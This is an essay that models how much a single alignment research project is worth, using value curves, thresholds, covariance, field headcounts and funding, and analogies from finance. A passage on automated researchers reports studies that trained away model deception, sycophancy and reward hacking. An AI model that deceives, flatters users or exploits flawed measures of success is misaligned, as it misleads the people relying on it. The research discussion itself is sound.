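For a given average chance of success, any uncertainty about the objective chance p makes work on the problem less valuable. If we are sure that p is 50%, the movability is 0.25α. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the variance of 0.2401 lowers the movability to 0.0099α, a reduction of 96%.

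Forethought applied the model to whether a surviving civilization goes on to achieve a mostly great future. Under the author's best guesses, uncertainty about p lowered the expected movability by about 60%. The author found these reductions surprisingly small, even for distributions on which the outcome looked almost completely predetermined.

The penalty lowers the slope, but the expected gain stays roughly linear in progress. Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, and use the logistic curve of the previous section, where α is 6.93. The safe project's expected gain is about 69 millionths, compared with 1,733 millionths if we were sure that p was 50%. The moderate gamble's expected gain is also about 69 millionths, because it is worth 3% more than the safe project if alignment is hard and 3% less if alignment is easy, and these differences almost cancel.

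More generally, the curvature of each possible logistic curve is at most α times its slope, and the same limit holds for the average of the curves. A project that is small on every possible curve is therefore also small on their average. This argument assumes that effort shifts the log-odds equally whether alignment is easy or hard. Without that assumption, Forethought's formula no longer holds.

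### When people know where the threshold is

Smoothing fails if people know that a threshold is just ahead. Suppose the rest of the field will deliver progress of exactly 1 and the threshold is at exactly 1.005. The safe project falls short and is worth nothing, while the moderate gamble has a 10% chance of securing the entire benefit. A small project should then seek variance, even if it has to give up a good deal of mean progress.

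However, it should seek only enough variance to clear the gap. The large gamble could get the world far past 1.005, but it has only a 0.2% chance of doing so. If the threshold were 1.0005, the safe project would be the best of the three, because it would be certain to succeed.

A milder version of the problem arises when our beliefs are spread out but have a spike at one point. The Global Priorities Project gives two examples. A task might combine a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that we know will take 1,000 units of effort, so the total is at least 1,000 and may well be only slightly more. Or a slow, repetitive method might be sure to work after 100,000 units, while a faster method may or may not exist. The probability that no faster method exists is then concentrated at 100,000.

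Even a tiny spike of probability can substantially change the comparison between projects if it is in the right place. Suppose we put 99.9% probability on the log-uniform distribution from 0.1 to 10 and the remaining 0.1% on a threshold of exactly 1.005. The spike adds 100 millionths to the moderate gamble's expected gain and nothing to the safe project's, so the gamble is worth about 46% more.

But a spike in T has this effect only if we also know how much progress everyone else will make, because the effect depends on the gap between the threshold and the field's progress. In these examples, we would have to know that gap to within about 0.01, which is the output of ten people in a field of a thousand. Even if we knew exactly what a solution requires, we would still have to forecast the field's progress that closely.

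Moral philosophers argue about thresholds of this kind in voting and shopping. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considered a shop that orders chickens in batches of, say, 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average buying one chicken causes one more to be ordered. Mark Budolfson objected that real shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers absorb small changes in demand, so a buyer can have good reason to think that no threshold is near, and the expected effect may be far below one chicken. Both can accept that the chance of making the difference is roughly f(x) · d, but they disagree about how large f(x) is.

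An alignment researcher could raise Budolfson's objection too, because the next small result clearly won't complete the field's work. Cotton-Barratt considered the same point for fusion, where another $100 spent today has practically no chance of producing a working reactor today. But the additional work should be judged by the difference it makes in the long run. For alignment, the relevant density is at the level of progress the field will have reached when the world needs a solution. That density isn't necessarily small just because the field is far from that level today.

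### Solving a problem sooner, or in time

Even a threshold in a known place doesn't always produce a step in value. In the second part of the reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt noted that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often brings the solution forward in time rather than determining whether anyone ever finds it. Cotton-Barratt had calculated in an earlier essay that, if other funders don't react to the extra money, an additional dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the number of dollars the world spends on the problem in the year it would otherwise find the solution.

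Suppose the threshold is known to be 1.005 units of progress and the field advances by 0.1 units a year. The safe project brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. The moderate gamble has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing it forward by a tenth of a year. The large gamble has a 1 in 500 chance of bringing it forward by five years, provided the field still has at least half a unit to go when the result arrives. Both gambles also average about four days. If each day of having the solution is worth the same, the three projects have exactly the same expected value, even though everyone knows where the threshold is.

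This reasoning doesn't apply when a solution is useless after a certain date. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of breaking a cypher to read a single message, using methods that nobody expects to need again. Moorhouse answered that the 2024 model was about solving a problem by a date or before some other event, and alignment may well be like that, if the field has to succeed before AI systems become too powerful to correct. If the deadline is fixed, the threshold is known and the field's progress is predictable, a project's expected contribution is again a step function of its progress, and the best project is the one that makes just enough progress to close the gap.

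An uncertain deadline smooths the step again. Suppose that the threshold is exactly 1.005 and the field advances by 0.1 a year, but the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in a four-year window. The field's progress at the deadline is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The safe project changes the outcome if that progress falls within 0.001 below the threshold, which has a 0.25% chance. The moderate gamble can make up a shortfall ten times as large but succeeds only one time in ten, so its chance is also 0.25%. The large gamble's chance is only about 0.1%, because the field is never more than 0.205 short and most of the gamble's half-unit of progress would be unneeded.

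## How large one project's share can be

The linear estimate works only for small projects, and the examples so far have assumed a field of about a thousand people. We can check that assumption against how many people work on alignment and how much funding they have.

### People and money

Nobody keeps an official count of alignment researchers. A tally from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, at nearly 70 active organizations, and about 500 more in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It estimated each organization's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It misses academics and company employees who work on safety without belonging to a safety organization, so the true number is probably higher. But "technical AI safety" also includes security and model testing, and not all of that work is alignment research.

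Safety staff at the big companies are especially hard to count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from March 2026, reported that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to provide numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, but gave no figures of their own. The 2025 tally had only 85 people at those three companies. Replacing the 85 with Glass.ai's 373 brings the field to about 900 people.

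An average researcher who works for as long as everyone else then contributes about 0.11% of the field's work, or 0.0011 on the progress scale. If 900 people work for five years, they put in 4,500 person-years, and one person's one-year project is about 0.0002 of the total. An average researcher would need four and a half years to contribute the safe project's 0.001. If the field grows, the share gets smaller.

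We could also estimate one project's share by counting papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,178 safety and reliability papers among the 9,439 generative AI papers that five leading companies and six universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. One paper is less than 0.1% of those 1,178. Its share of all alignment papers could be larger, because the category is wider than alignment, or smaller, because the eleven institutions are only part of the field.

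Funding has grown much faster than headcount. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The total includes policy work but excludes what AI companies spend on their own research. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

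Most projects get a very small share of alignment funding. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project. The programme has a total of £27 million, so the average grant is at most £450,000. OpenAI, one of the programme's backers, says grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. At the other extreme, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

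| Project | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One average researcher | About 900 people | 0.11% |
| A team of ten | About 900 people | 1.1% |
| An average Alignment Project grant | $1.85 billion in expected giving for 2026 | 0.03% |
| The grant to Resolution | $1.85 billion in expected giving for 2026 | 8.6% |

The logistic curve from the earlier calculation, where the chance of success is 1% at x = 1 and the odds double with every 0.1 of progress, shows whether these shares are small enough for the linear estimate to hold. If the team of ten is certain to deliver its share, the bend of the curve makes that share worth about 4% more than the linear estimate. Resolution's share is large enough for the bend to matter. If Resolution held about 9% of the field's resources every year and was as productive as everyone else, it would contribute about 0.09 of progress, which would be worth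 38% more than the linear estimate.

A few organizations may be larger still. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) states that Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by Ilya Sutskever, has raised a reported $8 billion. That is over four times what the thirteen funders expect to give this year. But the company wants to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, and nobody outside it knows how much of the money pays for alignment research.

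### Unequal researchers

These averages would be misleading if a few people did most of the work, and in science generally a few people do get much of the credit. In *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen linked 26 million papers to more than 4 million authors in 118 disciplines and found that the most-cited 1% had 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015.

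In a field of 900, the top 1% is nine people. If they made 21% of the progress, each would contribute about 2.3% of the total, which is 21 times the average but still a fairly small share. On the logistic curve, the bend would make each one's work worth 8% more than the linear estimate.

Newcomers usually don't know whether they will be stars. If they have no information about their own ability, they should expect to contribute the average, which is well above what the typical researcher contributes. They have a 1% chance of contributing as much as 21 average researchers. If we ignore differences among stars and differences among everyone else, the bend in the value curve adds about 2% to a newcomer's expected value. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because people within each group do differ.

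Citations are only a rough guide to progress. They probably exaggerate what the top 1% contribute personally, since the head of a large laboratory collects citations for work that many other people did, and some of that work would have happened anyway. But citations could understate the importance of a rare result that changes the direction of a field.

### When AI does the research

Counting people also leaves out AI systems, which now do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They described human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

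*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. The ten alignment failures it covered included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy the behavior of a stronger model, and they never saw the questions that a separate program used to score their work.

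The best methods reduced all ten failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study's first version, reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The improvements carried over to a test the agents didn't know about and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

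For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

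The comparison favored the agents because they could test and revise their methods, which the researchers couldn't, and because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest alignment researchers may not have been among the 28, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to score. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

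If cheap AI agents do much of the field's research, total progress grows and each human project becomes a smaller share of it. If everyone else makes ten times as much progress, a contribution that would have been 0.001 of the total is about 0.0001. This growth makes the linear estimate more accurate if the threshold could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, because the curve then bends more gradually as total progress increases. On the logistic curve, it makes little difference while success remains unlikely, because the project adds the same absolute amount of progress as before and the curve bends just as much over that distance.

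Cheap labor also lets one project become large. At $4 an hour, $8 million pays for a thousand agents working 2,000 hours each, though the processors for their experiments would cost extra. The field has fewer than a thousand people, and if the agents were as productive as average researchers, the project would double the field's output.

So far the evidence for this comes only from problems with a clear score, but some of that work is close to what companies do with their main products. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. One project with access to an unreleased model could therefore achieve a lot, at least on the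 failures the audit measures. But if every laboratory can run the same agents, a project would need more computing power, better access or a head start to get a larger share from them.

### The exception for breakthroughs

A project that might produce a breakthrough can be too large for the linear estimate even if only one person works on it. The large gamble has a 1 in 500 chance of success, but success would raise the world's progress from 1 to 1.5.

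On the logistic curve, that is enough for the odds to double five times. They start at 1 to 99, so a success changes them to 32 to 99:

New probability of a good outcome = 32 / (32 + 99) ≈ 24.4%

Gain if the gamble succeeds ≈ 24.4% − 1% = 23.4 percentage points

Expected gain ≈ 0.234 / 500 ≈ 469 millionths

The safe project's expected gain is 69 millionths, so the large gamble is worth nearly seven times as much, although both have the same mean. Even with the curvature term, the approximation underestimates the large gamble's value, at 185 millionths, because the curve is almost nineteen times as steep at 1.5 as at 1.

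The result depends heavily on the curve. If the chance of success at x = 1 is 50% instead of 1%, the large gamble is worth about half as much as the safe project, because much of its half-unit falls where success is already likely. If the threshold is log-uniform between 0.1 and 10, the gamble is worth 19% less than the safe project. So the pessimist's case for a breakthrough requires a curve that is nearly flat where the field will end up and much steeper half a unit further on, not just a belief in thresholds.

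The case for the large gamble also needs a believable estimate of its chance of success. On the pessimist's curve, the gamble beats the safe project if that chance is better than about 1 in 3,400. At 1 in 500 it is clearly the better choice, but at 1 in 5,000 it is worth about a third less than the safe project. I'd be surprised if anyone could reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an untried research idea.

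The field as a whole limits how common such projects can be. By definition, the rest of the field is expected to deliver 1. Suppose all of that came from a thousand large gambles like this one. Two would succeed on average, with a 14% chance that none did. The field's progress could then be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or more, and averaging the logistic curve over those possibilities gives an 18% chance of a good outcome instead of 1%. One additional large gamble would be worth about 1.3 times as much as the safe project, instead of seven times. The gamble's advantage is smaller here because somebody else's breakthrough might already have brought the world to the steep part of the curve, where the safe project's small amount of progress is more valuable.

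The sevenfold advantage therefore requires believing both that the rest of the field is almost certain to stop near 1 and that this project has a chance at something the others don't. A researcher with an unusual idea and a specific reason to think others have missed it might reasonably believe both. But if many researchers believe this about their own projects, most of them are wrong.

Small teams sometimes change a field. According to Mint, a core team of about a dozen people did most of the protein-folding work at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000. In 2020 their program, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, which no other group had come close to doing. But the team's contribution is smaller than the whole advance. The program learned from about 170,000 protein structures that other scientists had worked out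 over decades, and other groups would have kept improving their methods without DeepMind.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem also depended on other people's work, although he worked on it for years almost in secret. He could start only because Gerhard Frey had suggested that a conjecture about elliptic curves implied the theorem, and Ken Ribet had proved in 1986 that it did. Wiles then set out to prove enough of the conjecture to establish the theorem. The proof he announced in 1993 had a gap, which he repaired the next year with Richard Taylor's help. On an all-or-nothing view, Ribet's result achieved nothing in 1986 because it left the theorem unproved, even though Wiles's proof depended on it.

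The case also shows a weakness in reasoning from shares. If a proof needs two steps and nobody else would have supplied either one, removing either step loses the whole proof. Compared with a world without it, each step therefore contributes the whole result, and the two contributions add up to twice the total. So a project in a field of 900 can contribute much more than 1/900 of the total if it supplies a step that the others need and nobody else would take.

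## Results that depend on the state of the world

A project can contribute more in some circumstances than in others, and the same circumstances can change how much extra progress is worth. For example, a safety technique might work only on AI systems much like today's, so it helps only if very powerful AI arrives soon. In that case the rest of the field will have had little time to make progress, so extra progress could be unusually valuable. The linear estimate leaves this out because it multiplies the mean contribution by a single slope.

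### The covariance term

Suppose we don't know the progress X that the rest of the field will deliver. A small project's gain is then V′(X) · d, the product of two uncertain quantities. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the *covariance*, which measures how strongly the two quantities tend to be high together:

E[V′(X) · d] = E[V′(X)] · E[d] + Cov(V′(X), d)

The covariance is positive if the project tends to contribute more where the slope is high, and negative if it tends to contribute less there. It is zero under the argument's third premise, that a project's results are independent of whatever sets the slope. The formula also holds if the slope varies for some other reason, such as how hard alignment is.

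If we divide every possible contribution by ten, the curvature term from the earlier calculation falls a hundredfold, but the covariance and the mean term each fall only tenfold. So for a tiny project, we can ignore the curvature over the range of its possible contributions, but we still have to account for any correlation between its results and the slope.

If a flat world with slope 0.1 and a steep world with slope 0.5 are equally likely, the average slope is 0.3. The table compares three small projects, with values in millionths.

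| Project | Progress in flat world | Progress in steep world | Mean progress | Average slope × mean | Covariance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Works only in steep world | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 225 | +150 | 375 |
| Works only in flat world | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.00075 | 225 | −150 | 75 |

The project that works only in the steep world is the best of the three, although it makes a quarter less progress on average than the reliable one. It would be as good as the reliable project even if it added only 0.0012 in the steep world, which would be 40% less progress on average than the reliable project makes. In the earlier moderate gamble, the bend of the curve could make up for a shortfall of only about 3%.

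Variance doesn't explain the result, because the project that works only in the flat world has the same variance and is worth a fifth as much. A project that added either 0.0015 or nothing on a fair coin flip, regardless of the world, would also have the same mean and variance, and it would be worth 225 millionths, which matches the linear estimate.

We can get the same answers by weighting each world by its probability times its slope, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The steep world then gets a weight of 5/6 and the flat world 1/6. With these weights, the average contributions are 0.001, 0.00125 and 0.00025, and multiplying each by the average slope of 0.3 gives the expected gains in the table. So a small project should still maximise its average progress, as long as the average weights each world by both its probability and the value of progress there.

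The formula is standard in finance. Cochrane's *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* derives the price of an asset as its expected payoff, discounted at the safe interest rate, plus the covariance of the payoff with the value of extra money to the investor. Insurance is the extreme case, since people buy it knowing they will lose money on average because it pays when their house has burned down and they need the money most. But an asset whose payoff is unrelated to the investor's wealth gets no adjustment for risk, however volatile the asset or risk-averse the investor.

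Cochrane explains this by adding a small amount ξ of an asset with payoff x to someone's consumption c. The variance of consumption rises by 2ξ · cov(c, x) + ξ² · σ²(x), where σ²(x) is the variance of x. For a small holding, the ξ² term is negligible, so the asset's effect on the variance of consumption depends almost entirely on the covariance.

### Donors who get rich at the same time

In his 2013 essay on altruistic investing, Paul Christiano wrote that his first reaction was the argument from smallness, but he rejected it because people tend to give in proportion to their incomes. If the average investor does 10% better, any particular cause should have about 10% more money, so an additional dollar will do less good.

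This matters only if the altruist's investments do well at the same time as everyone else's. Christiano argued that they usually will. Two investors who hold different assets with the same expected return can both reduce their risk by swapping half of what they own, unless the assets are perfectly correlated. In an efficient economy, people keep making such trades until everybody's wealth rises and falls with the market. A donor who loses 10% in a bad year should therefore expect the other donors to have lost about 10% too, and the number of donors makes no difference.

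Christiano still concluded that altruists should hold risky investments, although the argument from smallness no longer supported this conclusion. Stocks had historically returned so much more than safe assets that they looked attractive even to someone with a logarithmic value curve, and he thought most causes had value curves closer to linear than that.

In 2023 the economist Philip Trammell took the objection further. He imagined a billionaire who wants 60% of a fortune in stocks and 40% in bonds, and who divides the money among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow that plan, the last should too. That manager shouldn't put everything in stocks just because $1 million is a small part of the total, since in a crash the manager's stocks will fall along with everyone else's.

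Trammell distinguished this shared risk, which economists call *systematic*, from *idiosyncratic* risk, which affects one investor alone. If a small donor gets a private chance to bet on a slightly favorable coin, the original argument holds, and the donor should bet nearly everything. The closest real case is a start-up, which is why Shulman's example of the Google engineer still holds. But start-ups also tend to rise and fall with the stock market, and more sharply. Trammell therefore advised donors who don't own one to invest especially cautiously, to offset the risk that founders bring to the same cause.

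His critics mostly accepted the logic but disputed the size of the correlation. One, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), pointed out that a year's stock prices barely affect much of what supports the rural poor. Governments in poor countries keep spending, foreign aid continues, and subsistence farming supplies about half the calories in rural Africa. The correlation is probably stronger over several decades, but the critic thought that only around a quarter of a typical long-lived endowment was meant to be spent that far ahead. Another critic noted that natural disasters, which create some of the greatest needs for donations, have little to do with the stock market.

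The curve might also be too flat for the correlation to matter much. Open Philanthropy had estimated that raising annual spending on the best global health charities by 10% lowers the value of the next dollar by about 3.8%. Trammell thought this figure was probably too low for this purpose, because it held other people's spending constant, while the concern is that everyone's spending changes together. He conceded that the long-run correlation might be weak. The disagreement is about how fast the slope changes and how closely donors' fortunes track one another. Both are measurable, but nobody has good figures for both.

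Governments have a similar problem. In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published a theorem that seemed to let a government ignore the risk of public projects, because it spreads that risk over so many taxpayers. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* restates that this holds only if a project's benefits are independent of the economy's systematic risk. Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, called this condition unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns closely follow national income.

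Gollier (2025, *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*) points out that Arrow and Lind stated the condition themselves. Most governments nevertheless use the same discount rate whether a project pays off in booms or in recessions. Using a model fitted to financial data, Gollier estimates that this does as much harm as permanently cutting consumption by 15% to 45%, depending on which single rate they use. That figure doesn't carry over to alignment research, but it shows that ignoring a correlation can do a lot of harm even when each project is small.

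### Where extra progress is worth most

In practice, a researcher has to work out which worlds are steep. A world can be steep because few other people will have done the work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applied this to the arrival of AI with roughly human-level general abilities. If it came within 20 years, the field would have done far less safety work by then than if it came 20 to 70 years later. Under a log-uniform threshold, the value of each person's work is inversely proportional to the total work done, so it is higher if AI arrives early.

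Cotton-Barratt collected rough estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. By their median answers, AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive early as late. But work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and late AI would eventually receive ten times as much work as early AI. Work aimed at early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

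This assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which total effort on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% increase today means 1% more at every later date. Late arrival is then no longer a disadvantage, because an early contribution has longer to grow. In this model, work aimed at late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

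The same reasoning applies to how fast AI develops once it becomes very capable. In a fast transition, governments and companies have less time to respond, so work already done makes up more of the total. But on a logistic curve, unlike the log-uniform one, a field that has done very little may be near the flat bottom, where extra progress adds almost no value.

The slope also depends on how valuable success would be, if V measures the value of the outcome rather than just the chance of avoiding disaster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research and development were fully automated by the end of 2035 rather than by the end of 2027. The main reason is that a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage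 point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought thinks that researchers who can start work immediately may well achieve that. Funders probably can't, since spending tens of billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years is hard. So two people who agree about the world can reasonably aim at different scenarios, because their contributions vary differently across scenarios.

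An essay on career planning shows how much the weights on different periods can change. It starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess about when the most important decisions about AI will happen, weighted by importance: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay then triples the weight on the years before 2029 and divides the weight on the years after 2036 by three, because one person's work should have more influence while fewer people are paying attention. The period before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, and the period after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%. This is enough to turn a two-year master's degree in public policy from a good investment into a bad one. The essay's author admits that the multipliers could be quite wrong.

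The value of progress can vary even more with the difficulty of alignment than with timing, because effort matters most where success is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, contested or very hard, with chances of success of 99%, 50% and 1%. On the logistic curve where the odds of success double with every 0.1 of progress, the slope is about 25 times as high in the contested world as in the other two. A method that adds 0.003 of progress only if alignment is easy raises the expected chance of success by 69 millionths. If it worked only in the contested world, the expected gain would be 1,733 millionths. The safe project's expected gain is between the two, at 623 millionths.

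A researcher could easily overrate the method that works if alignment is easy. It will do well in tests if today's models are easy to align, and it makes as much progress on average as the safe project.

### Following the field or hedging against it

A project's results can also be correlated with the rest of the field's progress. If X doesn't stray too far from its mean, x̄, we can approximate the covariance term by

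Cov(V′(X), d) ≈ V″(x̄) · Cov(X, d)

The curvature V″ appears again here, but d² does not. Where the value curve is convex, its slope is higher when the field does well, so a project is worth more if it tends to succeed when others do. Where the curve is concave, the more valuable projects are *hedges*, which succeed when others fail. The shape of the curve can therefore matter to a small project through the correlation between its results and the field's, rather than through the spread of its own results.

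Suppose the rest of the field is equally likely to deliver 0.8 or 1.2. A follower, such as a tool that improves the field's main technique, adds 0.002 only if the field reaches 1.2. A hedge, such as a fallback in case the main technique fails, adds 0.002 only if the field stops at 0.8. Both add 0.001 on average, the same as the safe project. The table gives their expected gains in millionths, calculated with the linear estimate in each world.

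| Project | Logistic curve, 1% chance at x = 1 | Threshold log-uniform from 0.1 to 10 | Logistic curve, 99% chance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 138 | 226 | 138 |
| Follower | 259 | 181 | 17 |
| Hedge | 17 | 271 | 259 |

The follower is worth about fifteen times as much as the hedge on the pessimist's curve, and the ratio is reversed on the optimist's curve. The curve for the log-uniform threshold also favors the hedge, but less strongly. Its slope is proportional to 1/X, so a small project's value is proportional to E[d/X], its average share of what the field delivers. Christiano reached the same formula for an investor who wants to control the largest possible share of the world's wealth.

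A fallback may be a poor choice for a pessimist, though people often think of it as the natural one. If the field's failure leaves the world at the foot of the curve, a little progress from a fallback won't rescue it. Delaney makes a similar point about timing in *What timelines to act on*: someone who thinks disaster very likely may do more good by preparing for longer timelines, where success is more achievable. This is one of several considerations Delaney lists on each side. Delaney finds it hard to say how they balance, but leans towards acting on timelines somewhat shorter than the median.

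A fallback could still be a good choice for a pessimist if it doesn't depend on the field's progress. We would then have to give it its own value curve, because adding its contribution to X would misrepresent what it does.

Most projects are probably followers to some extent, since nearly everyone makes more progress if alignment is easier than expected or AI research assistants are better. Suppose a typical project adds 0.0008 when the field delivers 0.8 and 0.0012 when it delivers 1.2. Such a project is worth about 17% more than the safe project on the pessimist's curve and 4% less under the log-uniform threshold. But this correlation affects most projects in about the same way, so it hardly changes their ranking.

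Some climate donors deliberately hedge. In a discussion of *Uncorrelated bets*, a commenter from the charity evaluator Founders Pledge explained that the organization looks for climate projects that do well when other efforts fail, because climate damage is nonlinear. If each additional degree of warming does more harm than the last, the value curve for emissions cuts is concave, and a cut is worth most in worlds where other policies have reduced emissions least.

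For AI safety, the donors are a source of correlation. *AI stocks could crash* observes that many of them have wealth tied to AI companies, so a crash could halve their capital and cut funding for the whole field at once. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the concern that these donors will be rich if AI goes smoothly and poor if it goes badly, when the need is greatest. It also gives the main counterargument, that AI shares might fall because AI has proved less powerful than expected, which would make safety funding less urgent.

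A donor could try to correct for this by *mission hedging*, or buying assets that do well in the worlds where the donor's cause most needs money. A climate foundation might hold oil shares, for example, and someone worried about rapid AI progress might buy shares that rise with it. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* tested this in a model and found that an additional dollar usually, though not always, did more good in the best ordinary portfolio, leveraged with borrowed money, than in the hedge. An asset chosen for its correlation can have a worse return for its risk, so a favorable covariance isn't enough by itself to justify buying it.

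### Misjudging which world is steep

The covariance term is useful only to people who can tell where the slope is high. In the two-world example, suppose a researcher's project works in only one world, which the researcher believes is the steep one. The project is worth 375 millionths if the researcher is right and 75 millionths if not. The reliable project is worth 300 millionths either way, so the researcher has to be more than 75% sure which world is steep before giving it up.

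At 50% confidence, the specialised project is worth 225 millionths, the same as if we ignored the covariance. Uncertainty about the slopes shrinks the covariance term towards zero, which moves the estimate back towards the linear one. The size of the difference in slope also matters. If the steep world's slope were only twice the flat world's, the specialised project would at best tie with the reliable one, even if we were certain which world was which.

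The evidence on timing doesn't support much confidence. In Cotton-Barratt's small survey, estimates of how much more work late AI would receive than early AI ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. With the other answers held at their medians, the lowest estimate makes work on early AI about half as valuable as work on late AI, and the highest makes it about ten times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's answers to another's could reverse the conclusion.

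The errors may also be systematic. Researchers can nearly always describe a world in which their favorite project would be decisive, and it is tempting to conclude that this world is the one that matters. Norway's government had a related problem with public investment. From 1997 to 2012 it set discount rates for large projects between 3.5% and 8%, depending on how closely their returns followed the economy. Gollier recounts that an official report then recommended a single 4% rate, partly because interested parties could use the freedom to estimate each project's risk to influence the result.

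Cotton-Barratt pointed out, however, that if AI has a 1% chance of arriving early, people who prepare for that will look foolish 99% of the time, and few want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted. The early scenario could therefore get too little work, which would make its slope even steeper.

Setting the covariance to zero assumes that progress is worth the same on average whether the project succeeds or fails. That assumption is reasonable for a broad technique that should help under most conditions, but poor for a project that works only if AI arrives within three years, or one that works only if alignment is easy. For those projects, a rough guess at the slope in each case is better than none. The guess should rest on something other people can check, such as how many researchers will have had time to work on the problem by the time AI arrives.

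## Decisions that cover many projects at once

A researcher who picks one project changes the field's progress by about a thousandth. A funder, a large laboratory or a government can choose for hundreds of projects, and a choice that big can move the world to parts of the value curve where the slope is very different. But these decision-makers need to know the shape of the curve mainly if their projects succeed or fail together.

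### How the spread of many projects adds up

Take N projects, each with mean contribution m and variance s². The mean of the total is Nm, however the projects are related. To find the variance, we square the sum of the N projects' deviations from their means. That gives N squares, which average s² each, and N(N − 1) products of one project's deviation with another's. If the correlation between any two projects is ρ, each product averages ρs², so

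Variance of the total = Ns² + N(N − 1)ρs²

The variance is Ns² if the projects are independent (ρ = 0) and N²s² if they all succeed or all fail together (ρ = 1).

A thousand independent moderate gambles, each with a variance of 0.000009, have a total variance of 0.009 and a standard deviation of 0.095. If all thousand depend on the same assumption, the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. Mean progress is 1 in both cases.

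### A thousand projects on the logistic curve

Suppose one person directs the whole field of a thousand projects. On the pessimist's logistic curve, the odds of success double with every 0.1 of progress. A thousand safe projects bring progress to exactly 1 and the chance of success to 1%.

If the projects are independent and each is a moderate gamble, about 100 succeed, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The chance rises to about 1.9% if progress is one standard deviation above the mean and falls to about 0.5% if it is one below. The average over all possible numbers of successes is 1.23%.

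If all the gambles depend on one assumption, there is a 1 in 10 chance that progress reaches 10. The odds then double 90 times and success is practically certain. Otherwise progress is 0, the odds halve ten times, and the chance is about 0.001%:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0.001% ≈ 10.0%

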